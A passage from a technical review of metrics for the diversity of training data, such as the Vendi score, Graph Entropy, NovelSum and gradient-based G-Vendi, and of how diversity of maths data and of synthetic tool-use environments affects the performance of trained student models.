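With the copy or the rewording, two-thirds of the requests are about music and one-third about transport, so the entropy is 0.64. With three unrelated requests, it is 1.10. The result depends on how many clusters the developer chooses.

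*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a score that needs no clusters. It starts from a table, K, of the similarities between every pair of texts. For the set with the copy, the table is

| | Play the music | Play the music | Call an Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the music | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Play the music | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Call an Uber | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next step is to find the table's eigenvalues. Multiplying most lists of numbers by the table changes their proportions, but a few special lists only get longer or shorter, and the eigenvalues are the factors by which they do so. Here the list (1, 1, 0) becomes (2, 2, 0), which gives an eigenvalue of 2. The list (0, 0, 1) stays the same, which gives 1, and (1, −1, 0) becomes all zeros, which gives 0. Dividing the eigenvalues by the number of texts produces 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which add up to 1 like the shares of a mixture. If λᵢ (lambda) stands for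 these values, then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The zero eigenvalue contributes nothing, so the sum is (2/3) × 0.405 + (1/3) × 1.099 = 0.637, and the score is exp(0.637), or about 1.9. Two identical texts and an unrelated one count as slightly fewer than two texts because one of the two distinct texts appears twice. With the rewording, the eigenvalues are 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, and the score is 2.35.

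When any two texts in a set are either identical or unrelated, the Vendi score equals the effective number based on Shannon entropy. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers, including the simpler one based on the sum of squared shares, which would give a set of two identical texts and one unrelated text a score of 1.8.

Graph Entropy, another embedding-based score, uses the distances between texts. For each text, a program divides the text's distance to each other text by the sum of those distances, which gives shares that add up to 1. It then calculates the entropy of each text's shares and adds up the entropies. "Call an Uber" is equally far from both copies, so its shares are 1/2 and 1/2 and its entropy is 0.69. Each copy has shares of 0 and 1 and an entropy of 0, so the total is 0.69.

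| Score | With a copy | With a rewording | All unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| Vendi score | 1.89 | 2.35 | 3.00 |
| Graph Entropy | 0.69 | 1.59 | 2.08 |

All the embedding-based scores in the table rank the unrelated set highest, but they can differ widely on other sets. If the developer copies every request in the unrelated set once, the Vendi score stays at 3, while Graph Entropy rises from 2.08 to 8.32 even though the copies add nothing new. Graph Entropy also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the distances. Three nearly identical requests, each at a distance of 0.01 from the others, would still have a Graph Entropy of 2.08, but their Vendi score would be about 1.05.

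The Vendi score is very sensitive to the embedding model. Suppose a dataset has 100 texts and every pair has the same similarity. If one embedding model puts that similarity at 0.2, the Vendi score is about 63, but if another puts it at 0.7, the score is about 7. In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, metaphors that compared time to different things typically had a similarity of about 0.7, so 100 metaphors with 100 different ideas might score only about 7. A Vendi score is therefore more useful for comparing datasets under one embedding model than as a literal count of distinct texts.

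### Testing the scores on texts of known diversity

Su and colleagues built a benchmark called EmbDivBench to find out which scores work best. They collected 21 embedding-based scores and sorted them into four families. Distance-based scores combine the distances between pairs of embeddings. Geometry-based scores measure the space the embeddings take up. Distribution-based scores, such as the Vendi score, mostly use entropy. Graph-based scores treat the texts as a network of linked points.

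Every dataset had 10,000 items. For each of the three components of diversity (variety, balance and disparity), the researchers made five datasets in which only that component changed:

- For variety, the number of categories rose from 10 to 50.
- For balance, there were always 50 categories, but the split ranged from equal shares to one category holding half of the items and the next four holding 30%.
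- For disparity, there were 50 equally common categories, drawn from between 10 and 50 broader groups.

They did this once with simulated points and once with sentences from Wikipedia, where the categories were topics and the broader groups were domains such as the humanities. A score passed if it put the five datasets in the right order. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the correct order, 0.9 if two neighbouring datasets are swapped, and −1 for the reverse order.

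On the simulated points, six scores, including mean pairwise distance, had average correlations of at least 0.9 on all three components and varied little between runs. No score met both conditions on real text, where the average correlation of mean pairwise distance fell by about half. The Vendi score and Graph Entropy did better than mean pairwise distance on all three components, on both kinds of data.

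Graph Entropy did best overall on real text, with an average correlation of 0.88. The best score in each of the other families was close behind:

| Score | What it measures | Average correlation on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | How evenly each text's distances are spread | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia | How far texts lie from the centre of their cluster | 0.85 |
| Chamfer Distance | How far each text is from its nearest neighbour | 0.82 |
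| Vendi score | Entropy of the eigenvalues | 0.77 |

Disparity was the hardest component to measure. Graph Entropy scored 0.80 on it with the main embedding model but only 0.50 with another. It averaged 0.61 across three embedding models, below the 0.70 of MST Dispersion, which measures the shortest set of links that would connect all the texts. One measure that ranked the simulated datasets perfectly by disparity scored only 0.24 on real text.

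Su and colleagues recommend Graph Entropy for general use, with the Vendi score as an alternative that takes less computation, and advise against mean pairwise distance. Graph Entropy tends to grow with the number of texts, which did not matter in the benchmark because every dataset was the same size. A developer who wants to know whether another 10,000 examples made a dataset more diverse would need to compare samples of equal size.

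The benchmark also checks only whether a score puts the datasets in the right order. A score that rose by a tiny amount at each level would get a perfect result, so a developer can't use the correlations to judge whether a given increase is large enough to matter. The topic labels are also imperfect, since 17.9% of the sentences in a hand-checked sample of 750 had no clear connection to their topic.

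Defining diversity differently can also change how the scores rank. In *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective*, Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) drew eight pairs of point patterns. In each pair, they considered one pattern richer in structure, for example because it had more loops or clusters. DCScore was among the best scores on EmbDivBench's simulated points, but it picked the richer pattern in only three pairs. The Vendi score picked it in seven, and the researchers' own score picked it in all eight.

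### Different topics, same procedure

No result on EmbDivBench can show whether a score detects different procedures, because the categories are topics and the researchers trained no students. In mathematics, topic and procedure often come apart, as in these two problems:

- One pump fills a tank in 6 hours and another fills it in 3. How many hours do they take together?
- An engineer connects a 6-ohm resistor and a 3-ohm resistor in parallel. What is their combined resistance in ohms?

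Suppose one problem asks how long two pumps take to fill a tank together if they take 6 and 3 hours alone, and another asks for the combined resistance of a 6-ohm and a 3-ohm resistor in parallel. Both are solved by computing 1 / (1/6 + 1/3) = 2, but an embedding model would probably place them far apart because one is about plumbing and the other about electronics. If the pump problem instead asked how much longer the slower pump takes than the faster one, the text would hardly change, but the solution would be a single subtraction. A score based on embeddings would therefore probably rate the two pump problems as less diverse than the original pump problem and the resistor problem, even though the two pump problems require two procedures and the other pair requires only one.

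In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference inside language models. Eight open models solved 3,800 problems from five sources. The researchers then ran each solution through the model again and recorded how active each part of the network was and how large its gradient was. A program grouped the solutions by these measurements without being given their topics. For comparison, it also grouped them by the words they contained.

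When the program grouped solutions by their words, more than 70% of the solutions in a group shared a topic in 81.8% of the groups. When it grouped them by measurements from inside the network, only 36.9% of the groups passed that threshold, and about half of those came from a source with only one topic label anyway. Two language models judged that between 77% and 82% of the groups based on the network's measurements shared a specific method of solution, compared with 6% to 11% of randomly assembled groups.

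Goudarzi and colleagues also asked the models to solve 50 problems by different methods. Depending on the model, 60% to 96% of the problems had solutions in more than one group. For seven of the eight models, 70% to 84% of paraphrased problems stayed in their original group. The two percentages aren't directly comparable and may exaggerate the contrast between different methods and paraphrases, because the first is a share of whole problems and the second is a share of individual paraphrases.

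The researchers conclude that a dataset with equal numbers of problems on each topic can still be unbalanced in its methods. They did not train student models on data balanced by method, so they did not test whether doing so helps in practice.

Their text comparison used word counts, but embeddings have a similar weakness. Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, collected 270 pairs of mathematical statements that have the same meaning but use the vocabulary of different fields, such as set theory and category theory. The best existing embedding model ranked a statement's partner first only 25.0% of the time, and statements mostly clustered by field.

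The embeddings did partly reflect the equivalence, since the same model put the partner among the ten nearest statements 77.4% of the time. But a diversity score depends on the distances themselves, so if those distances mostly reflect differences in vocabulary, the score will too. *MathNet* (2026) reports a related failure in a search through 117,088 problems. No model reliably found the hardest rewritten versions of a problem, and a common mistake was to match keywords such as "triangle" or "polynomial".

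One response is to compare something closer to the procedure than the text is. G-Vendi, for example, applies the Vendi formula to gradients.

### Do students trained on higher-scoring data do better?

A diversity score that misses procedures could still be useful if it predicted how well students would do. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 existing scores with the results of students fine-tuned on 53 datasets. Each dataset had 10,000 instructions with answers. Some datasets were random samples, others were selected for variety, and 24 repeated between 1 and 5,000 different examples until they reached full size. GPT-4 graded the students on two tests of general chat, and the researchers combined the grades into a single result.

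Mean pairwise distance can fail to detect repetition. In one experiment, a dataset of 100 examples, each copied 100 times, had a mean pairwise distance of 0.634, the same as a random sample of 10,000 examples. Yet the students' combined result was −1.35 with the repetitive dataset, compared with 1.20 with the random sample. Only about 1% of the pairs in the repetitive dataset consist of two copies of the same example. The rest are about as far apart as any random pair, so the average hardly changes.

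Yang and colleagues designed a score called NovelSum to avoid this problem by giving more weight to close neighbours. It adds up the novelty of every example, where

novelty of an example = Σ (1/rank) × density factor × distance

The sum runs over all the other examples, ranked from nearest to farthest starting at 1. The density factor is larger in crowded regions, so small differences count for more in subjects such as maths and code, where many examples lie close together. Without this factor, the three sets of voice requests would score 2.5 with the copy, 2.9 with the rewording and 4.5 with the unrelated request.

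The researchers measured how closely each score tracked the students' results, using an average of two correlation coefficients.

| Score | Students based on LLaMA-3-8B | Students based on Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Share of different words in each text | −0.27 | −0.30 |

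The heavily copied datasets probably account for much of the high correlation of 0.97, since they were extreme in both diversity and results. Developers rarely have to choose between a normal dataset and one example copied 10,000 times. NovelSum still put the five ordinary selections from the main pool for LLaMA in nearly the right order, with one neighbouring pair swapped, although the differences between the selections were small.

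NovelSum's success also depends on its settings. Doubling the exponent on the rank weight lowered the correlation for LLaMA from 0.97 to 0.81, and removing the weight lowered it to 0.55. The result for Qwen is some evidence that the settings work for more than one model.

Su and colleagues object that such correlations don't prove that a score measures diversity, because something else may improve the students. The quality of the examples is an obvious candidate. Yang and colleagues tried to keep quality constant by drawing most of the datasets from the same pool and applying no quality filter, but a few datasets came from single sources. One of these was Dolly, which a company's employees wrote. It had a low NovelSum score and poor results, but its answers may have been less varied, worse, or both. Selecting examples that are far apart could also favour longer or harder ones.

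In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned student models on datasets of fixed size. The average length of the training answers correlated with the students' results at 0.73. The entropy of the tokens in the answers came next at 0.58, and no score computed from the instructions exceeded 0.42.

To test whether length explained the benefit of varied tokens, Li and colleagues built datasets with answers of about 500 tokens each. Student models still did better when the answers contained a wider range of tokens, so length alone can't be the cause. But selecting for a wider range of words instead of tokens gave no clear benefit. If varied content were the cause, both methods should have helped. The same language model wrote the training answers and judged the students, so the students may have scored well partly by picking up its style.

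A higher diversity score can even accompany lower accuracy. In *Predict Training Data Quality via Its Geometry in Metric Space*, Ba, Abolhasani and Pan (2025) trained BERT, an older language model, to classify texts from several collections. Each training set had 500 examples, chosen from the centre of a collection, from its edges, or at random. The examples from the edges had the highest average Vendi score, 1.160, but gave the lowest accuracy, 83.2%. The random examples scored 1.151 and gave 84.5%. However, the difference in accuracy is about as large as the typical variation between runs, and the Vendi scores are nearly identical. A score of 1.16 for 500 texts also means that the embeddings were nearly the same for almost all of them, so there was little variation for the Vendi score to measure.

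## Maths problems and the gradients they produce

One way to control the variety of a maths dataset is to choose how many problems to start from and have a language model rewrite each one many times. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They varied the number of starting problems, or seeds, but kept the dataset the same size.

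### Growing a dataset from a few seeds

GSM8K has about 7,400 training problems. Wang and colleagues made seven datasets, using between 0.1% and 10% of these problems as seeds. GPT-4.1 rewrote the seeds to bring each dataset to roughly 7,400 problems, including the seeds. The smallest seed set had about seven problems, each rewritten 999 times, and the largest had about 740, each rewritten nine times. The prompt asked for a similar problem with new names and a new context, so most of the differences between rewrites of one seed are probably superficial.

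To score the datasets, the researchers compared each one with a reference set that contained one rewrite of every training problem. They computed embeddings for all the problems and solutions, and from these they calculated

fidelity = exp(−n/κ)

diversity = exp(−(m − n)/κ)

Here n is the average distance from an item in the dataset to the nearest item in the reference set. m is the smallest average distance possible when the two sets are matched so that every reference item receives an equal share of the dataset (optimal transport). κ (kappa) is the average distance between two random reference items.

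For example, suppose the embeddings are points on a line and the reference set has one problem at 0 and one at 10, so κ is 5. A dataset with two problems at 1 has an n of 1, but one of them has to be matched with the reference problem at 10, so m is (1 + 9)/2, or 5. Its fidelity is 0.82 and its diversity is 0.45. If the two problems are at 1 and 9 instead, fidelity is still 0.82 but diversity is 1.

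Datasets with more seeds had higher diversity scores. Wang and colleagues then trained students based on Llama-3.2-1B on each dataset and tested them on GSM8K's test problems. Accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the diversity score (correlation 0.97). Fidelity had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy. The rewriting did not lower accuracy, since a student trained on the reference set did better than one trained on the original problems.

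The experiment is good evidence that a thousand rewrites of each of seven problems are much less useful for training than ten versions of each of 740. It is weaker evidence for the diversity score, because the number of seeds drives both the score and the accuracy, and a developer who knows that number could use it instead of the score. The score also needs a reference set that covers everything the developer wants to cover. The test problems came from the same collection as the seeds, so the results don't show how the students would do on other kinds of maths.

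### Computing a diversity score from gradients

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, proposed a score that needs no reference set and uses gradients instead of embeddings. They call it G-Vendi. A program computes it in four steps:

1. It feeds each problem and its solution to a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and computes the gradient of the loss on the solution. It then scales the gradient to a length of 1. The model's parameters never change.
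2. It compresses each gradient from about half a billion numbers to 1,024.
3. It compares every pair of compressed gradients, which gives a table of similarities.
4. It applies the Vendi formula to the table.

To compress a gradient, the program gives each of its numbers a random plus or minus sign and adds them up. It does this 1,024 times with different signs, but uses the same signs for every example. This approximately preserves the similarity between gradients. For example, the short gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 0.96. With two plus signs, the sums are 1.4 and 1.4, and their product is 1.96. With a plus and a minus, the sums are −0.2 and 0.2, and their product is −0.04. The two products average 0.96, which is the original similarity. With 1,024 random patterns of signs, the average is close to the true value.

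Compression also makes the third step practical. A set of 100,000 examples has about five billion pairs, but the eigenvalues for the Vendi formula can be computed from a table with only 1,024 rows and columns. This limits the score to at most 1,024, however many kinds of problem the dataset contains.

The reason for using gradients comes from a standard approximation. If a model takes one small training step on example A, then

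reduction in loss on example B ≈ step size × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

Two training examples with the same gradient therefore help with the same test problems, so the second adds little. If a developer doesn't know what the test problems will be, training examples whose gradients point in many directions are more likely to include one that helps with each problem.

### Which problems have similar gradients?

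Because the program computes the loss only on the solution, G-Vendi depends more directly on how a problem is solved than a score based on the text of the problem does. In the earlier example, two problems about pumps looked alike but needed different procedures, while a problem about resistors needed the same procedure as the first pump problem. Suppose the embeddings of the two pump problems have a similarity of 0.9, and those of the first pump problem and the resistor problem have a similarity of 0.2. Suppose also that their gradients have the opposite pattern. The Vendi formula then gives:

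| Pair | Score from embeddings | Score from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Two pump problems, different procedures | 1.22 | 1.96 |
| Pump and resistor problems, same procedure | 1.96 | 1.22 |

Jung and colleagues describe a problem about three children's Pokémon cards, where each child's number depends on another's and the question asks for the total. Its nearest neighbour by gradient is about lemons but has the same chain of comparisons. Its nearest neighbour by embedding is also about Pokémon cards, but ends with one child dividing the cards among four people. In another example, a problem about quarters and nickels in a piggy bank is closest by gradient to one about stocks and bonds, and both solutions begin by naming an unknown quantity.

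However, the examples also suggest that gradients reflect the wording of the solution. In a third pair, the first solution multiplies and adds to find how many maths problems two friends practised, while the second halves and subtracts to count green fish. Yet both open with "Given", restate a number from the problem and go on to "we can calculate". In one of the clusters that the researchers present as sharing a strategy, all four solutions also open with nearly the same phrase about working step by step. The researchers chose these clusters for being easy to interpret, and acknowledge that many others are not.

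### Predicting results on unfamiliar tests

To test G-Vendi, Jung and colleagues needed many datasets that differed in diversity but not in size or quality. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write 1.5 million maths problems with solutions, showing it five random examples each time. They also made 1.5 million examples for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

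They then took 300 subsets from the two pools. The maths subsets had 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples, and the language inference subsets had 10,000 or 50,000. Random subsets were all about equally diverse, so the researchers also built some by drawing evenly from different clusters and others by repeatedly adding examples similar to those already chosen. They made more by mixing these subsets.

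They trained a student on each subset and tested it on seven benchmarks that supplied none of the starting examples. To keep easy benchmarks from dominating, they divided each student's accuracy by the accuracy of a student trained on the whole pool. The table lists the rank correlation between each diversity score and the students' results.

| Score | Maths | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
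| Entropy of labelled skills | 0.81 | – |
| Vendi score from embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of two-word phrases | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average perplexity | −0.63 | 0.60 |

The embeddings came from a model 14 times as large as the one that supplied the gradients. G-Vendi's advantage over the embeddings was clear in maths but small in language inference. The second-best method in maths used a language model to label the skills each problem needs, and it is the closest of these methods to counting procedures.

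Some subsets of 10,000 examples gave better results than less diverse subsets of 100,000. The number of examples mattered more on new problems from GSM8K and MATH, the two collections that supplied the starting examples. Very low diversity still made results worse on these problems, but above that level more diversity didn't always help.

Jung and colleagues also made two datasets of 100,000 maths problems each, to separate the effects of varied reasoning from those of varied stories. The generator worked from 10,000 seeds and 100 personas for the first dataset, and from 100 seeds and 10,000 personas for the second. The table shows the results for samples from each.

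| Sample | Student's result | G-Vendi | Vendi score from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 examples, many seeds | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| 10,000 examples, many personas | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |
| 50,000 examples, many seeds | 63.5 | 103.6 | 30.8 |
| 50,000 examples, many personas | 42.1 | 87.9 | 31.2 |

The dataset with few seeds and many personas had the higher embedding score, though only slightly in the larger samples. The other dataset had the higher G-Vendi score and produced better students. The student learned less from even 50,000 examples of the first dataset than from 10,000 of the second. This matches the result of Wang and colleagues' experiment, and here the tests were out of distribution.

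### Generating problems in sparse regions

A developer can also use gradients to decide which new examples to keep. Jung and colleagues' method, Prismatic Synthesis, sorts the examples in an existing dataset into clusters with similar gradients, using one cluster for every 100 examples. A language model writes new problems after seeing five examples from the dataset. The program assigns each new problem to a cluster and keeps it only if that cluster is among the smaller half of the clusters. The process then repeats with the enlarged dataset.

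Suppose a dataset of 100 problems has four clusters, with 60, 25, 10 and 5 problems, and the generator writes another 100 in the same proportions. Keeping all of them would leave the effective number of clusters at 2.3. Keeping only the 15 in the two smallest clusters would raise that number to 2.8, but would discard the other 85. In later rounds, the rare kinds should appear more often among the examples shown to the generator, so it may write more of them.

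The program has to assign every new problem to one of the existing clusters, so it might put an entirely new kind of problem in a large cluster and discard it.

Jung and colleagues used the method to expand about 94,000 maths problems into PrismMath, a dataset of one million. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote three solutions to each new problem, and they kept the problem only if at least two of the answers agreed. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student and compared it with other models of that size trained on solutions from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

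| Student | Average of seven maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 54.1% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 59.3% |
| OpenR1-Qwen-7B | 71.1% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 72.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.8% |
| PrismMath-7B | 75.3% |

PrismMath-7B beat R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on six of the seven benchmarks and had the best score of any model on four. The margin was often small. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, PrismMath-7B scored 57.1% and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 54.7%, each with a standard error of almost two points.

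For language inference, growing a set of 103,000 examples into 515,000 raised a student model's average score on eight benchmarks from 65.7% to 74.3%. A student trained on a 943,000-example mixture of three standard datasets averaged 66.2%.

These comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing examples by gradient, because the datasets also differ in who wrote the problems and solutions and how the developers filtered them. A more direct comparison used maths data made without the gradient step, either with the same kind of prompt or with added personas. Students trained on those datasets stopped improving somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 examples, while results with Prismatic Synthesis kept improving. Personas helped at first, but their advantage disappeared as the datasets grew.

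The two alternatives stopped at 100,000 examples, so their performance at a million is unknown. The earlier experiment gives a reason to doubt that it would have stayed flat. Its pool of 1.5 million problems also came from plain prompts with five examples, and students trained on even the best subsets of 100,000 reached only about 80% of the performance that the whole pool gave. The two experiments used different benchmarks and students of different sizes, which may explain the disagreement.

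### Does gradient diversity cause the improvement?

The subsets all come from one pool, so their examples were made in the same way. But selection may still change the examples' length, difficulty or share of wrong answers, as it may with NovelSum. Jung and colleagues warn that the strong correlation depends on careful control of quality, so G-Vendi alone can't determine which of two unrelated datasets is better. For instance, a wrong solution may have an unusual gradient, which would raise the score.

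Deliberately raising G-Vendi is a more direct test of cause. *Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did this with web text for pretraining. The two papers share an author, Yejin Choi, so this isn't a fully independent replication. The *Spokes* method gives every document a weight, adjusts the weights over fewer than 20 rounds to maximise G-Vendi, and keeps the documents with the highest weights. It can also use a separate quality rating for each document.

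They applied it to two web collections, DCLM and the less heavily filtered FineWeb. For each selection method, they trained a one-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens and averaged its scores on ten benchmarks.

| Selection | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Semantic deduplication | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| G-Vendi only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Quality only | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| G-Vendi and quality | 54.0 | 46.5 |

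Selecting for G-Vendi alone raised the average score of a training batch from 315 to 520 but improved the student by only about half a point. That gain could be chance, since Lee and colleagues give no margin of error, and on FineWeb one benchmark score rose by 6.9 points while another fell by 6.6. Adding G-Vendi to the quality rating gave larger gains of 1.0 and 1.9 points over quality alone.

Document length may also have contributed. The documents chosen by gradient averaged 1,482 tokens and the random ones 1,230, even though the selection program used at most the first 768 tokens of each document.

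Even if G-Vendi partly measures how solutions are worded, it might still predict results, because varied wording can be useful in itself. Niklaus and colleagues found a possible example when they had several small models turn web pages into maths problems for pretraining. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from Qwen3, all had a separate problem and solution, but 115 began with identical text. Only 68% of SmolLM2's problems had complete solutions, but no opening appeared more than three times, and models trained on its text did better.

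The researchers blame Qwen3's repetitive format, which they call template collapse. But SmolLM2's training had included rewriting tasks, and most of its advantage came from reading comprehension rather than maths. Across a wider group of generators, consistent formatting had a weak negative correlation (−0.29) with student results.

### The choice of model, the cost and the size of the dataset

G-Vendi depends on the model that supplies the gradients. When Jung and colleagues switched to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the rank correlation with maths results on subsets of 10,000 was 0.91, about the same as the 0.90 with their usual model. With the base version of the usual model, without chat tuning, the correlation fell to 0.77, close to what embeddings achieved on the larger subsets. Gradients from a model of this size may also fail to reflect similarities that a stronger model's would, since gradients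 reflect meaning better in more capable models.

Computing a gradient takes a backward pass through the network as well as the forward pass that an embedding needs, so Lee and colleagues saved time by using only the last few layers. For the base model Qwen3-0.6B, similarities computed from the last two layers had a correlation of 0.93 with those from the whole network. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the model behind the original G-Vendi results, the correlation was 0.26 with two layers and 0.92 with three. A developer who takes this shortcut therefore needs to check it on each new model. Lee and colleagues used just 100 documents for their check.

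Once the researchers had the gradients, choosing the documents took about 8 processor-hours on an H100, compared with 16 for semantic deduplication and 576 for training one student. They still name the computation needed for the gradients as a key limitation. This computation would be easier to justify if developers reused the selected data for several large models.

Even with the right model, a G-Vendi score can rise simply because the sample is larger. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) proves that the logarithm of the Vendi score rises, on average, as a sample from the same source gets bigger. In Jung and colleagues' dataset with only 100 seeds, G-Vendi rose from 52 at 10,000 examples to 88 at 50,000, although the seeds and the generator were the same. As with Graph Entropy, only samples of equal size can be compared fairly.

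Because G-Vendi scales every gradient to the same length, a type of problem that the student has already mastered counts as much towards the score as one it can't solve. The score can therefore rise when a developer adds problems that differ from the rest of the dataset but teach the student nothing new.

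## Tool-use agents: new apps or more tasks in the same apps

A maths problem usually contains everything needed to solve it. An agent, a model that works through a task by taking actions, also has to find information and change things in software. Its training tasks therefore need an environment, a simulated setting such as a shopping app where the agent acts and a program scores the result. A developer who can produce 10,000 tasks has to decide whether to write them for a few apps or many.

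Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple studied this choice in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026). Their pipeline, SynthAPI, varies the number of apps, tasks and databases separately, and they trained 849 student models on different combinations.

### How SynthAPI makes apps and tasks

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes each app from scratch. It first lists the actions a user can take, such as returning an item or applying a promo code. It then defines the types of record the app stores, such as products and orders, and writes Python functions that read or change those records. The functions are the agent's tools. The median app has 144 tools and 81 user actions.

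Each task takes four more steps:

1. **Instruction.** The program picks some of the listed actions, usually two, and the generator writes a short instruction that uses them.
2. **Checker.** The generator writes a program that inspects the database and reports whether the agent has completed the task.
3. **Starting database.** For the instruction "buy a red mug", the generator creates a red mug and the user's account details. It can then add distractor data, which consists of realistic records that the task doesn't need.
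4. **Solver.** The generator writes a program that completes the task using the app's own functions. SynthAPI keeps the task only if the checker rejects the starting database and accepts the database after the solver has run.

The last step removes impossible tasks. It can't remove every faulty one, because the same model writes the checker and the solver and could misread the instruction both times.

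The agent doesn't see the tools in advance. It looks up the available apps, their tools and the instructions for each tool, then writes Python code to use them. This routine is the same in every app.

### The four controls

Szot and colleagues varied four numbers:

- A is the number of apps.
- T is the number of instructions per app.
- S is the number of starting databases per instruction.
- D is the number of batches of data in each database. At D = 1 the database holds only what the task needs, and higher values add distractors.

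The number of tasks is A × T × S, while D makes each task harder without changing the count. A new app adds new tools and record types. A new instruction in an existing app may require a new procedure or reuse an existing one. A new database usually produces a near-duplicate task because the instruction, checker and solver stay the same, although the agent may have to search different records.

The researchers generated 458,752 tasks across 64 apps. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, attempted each task up to four times. They kept its first success as the task's only demonstration and dropped tasks it never solved. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5 students with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on different selections of these demonstrations.

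They tested every student on AppWorld, a benchmark with nine apps and 457 functions, and on 100 tasks in four new SynthAPI apps. AppWorld tasks can involve several apps, whereas each SynthAPI task uses only one. To combine the two tests, they calculated the following for each and took the average:

score = (success rate − starting success rate) / (best success rate of any student − starting success rate)

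A student that starts at 20% and reaches 45% scores 0.5 if the best student reaches 70%. Half of the combined score comes from apps written by the same generator as the training apps, so the combined score probably overstates how well the students would do with unrelated software.

### Eight apps or sixty-four

With one database per instruction, eight apps gave the best results for budgets of 64 to 512 tasks, and 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks upward. At 512 tasks, students learned more from 64 tasks in each of eight apps than from eight tasks in each of 64 apps. At 4,096 tasks, they learned more from 64 tasks in each of 64 apps than from 512 tasks in each of eight. The other model sizes showed the same trend.

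Narrow data therefore worked better when data was scarce. Szot and colleagues suggest that concentrating on fewer tools and record types gives larger gains at first. A student model may also need only a few apps to learn the shared routine of looking up tools and calling them. Eight apps are also not very narrow, because with 144 functions each they contain more than 1,000 tools.

There is less evidence for the smallest training sets, because the experiment used at least eight instructions per app. This meant that 64 tasks could cover only eight apps, and 64 apps required at least 512 tasks. But the researchers found a similar reversal in SimSAT, a dataset from another pipeline. With 128, 256 or 512 tasks, 32 apps generally gave worse results than 8 or 16, but with 1,024 tasks, 32 apps did better than 16.

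As the budget grew, students trained on eight apps levelled off well below those trained on 64. Szot and colleagues argue that the apps had not run out of material, because even 1,024 tasks per app used a median of only 51% of the tools. But a typical app has 81 user actions and each task uses about two, so 1,024 tasks would use each action about 25 times on average, and many of the later tasks may have been near-duplicates.

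### Other tests of wider coverage

Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) ran their own fixed-budget comparison in *Simulate to Generalize*. They used SimSAT, in which a language model makes up the apps' responses, so nobody has to build the apps. They spread 3,524 demonstrations across 3 to 12 subject areas, such as finance and travel, and fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter student on each set. Its combined success rate on AppWorld and OfficeBench, a test of office tasks, rose from 62.5% to 67.7% as the number of areas grew. They added the areas in only one order, so some of the gain could come from the later areas being more relevant to the tests.

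Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIVE*, trained agents to answer questions with real search, data and analysis tools. A student model trained on 12,000 demonstrations from four specialist fields did better on out-of-distribution tests than one trained on 48,000 demonstrations that used only web search and browsing. Some of the tests favoured the smaller dataset because they covered finance and medicine, two of its four fields.

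A second comparison in the same paper is fairer. Both datasets started with 12,000 finance demonstrations and grew to 48,000, but one used only finance tools while the other added tools from other fields. Both improved the student, but its gains levelled off sooner with the finance-only dataset.

Other papers report that agents improve as the number of environments grows. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85, but the first step adds 25 environments and the second adds only 10. Adding environments usually adds tasks too, so such results don't show which of the two helped.

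Environments can also interfere with one another. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on up to 200 visual environments with a fixed amount of computation, and performance rose and fell as they added more. In a separate test, students trained on a single environment each averaged 48.4, while one student trained on a mixture of environments averaged 43.2. When text descriptions replaced the images, the averages were much closer, at 70.4 and 69.5. Tool-use agents that work in text may therefore suffer less from this interference.

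### More databases for the same instruction

Szot and colleagues next held the number of tasks constant and varied the number of databases per instruction. One database per instruction was best for 32 to 512 tasks, two were best for 512 to 4,096, and four were best beyond that. With 8,192 tasks, 2,048 instructions with four databases each worked better than 8,192 instructions with one each.

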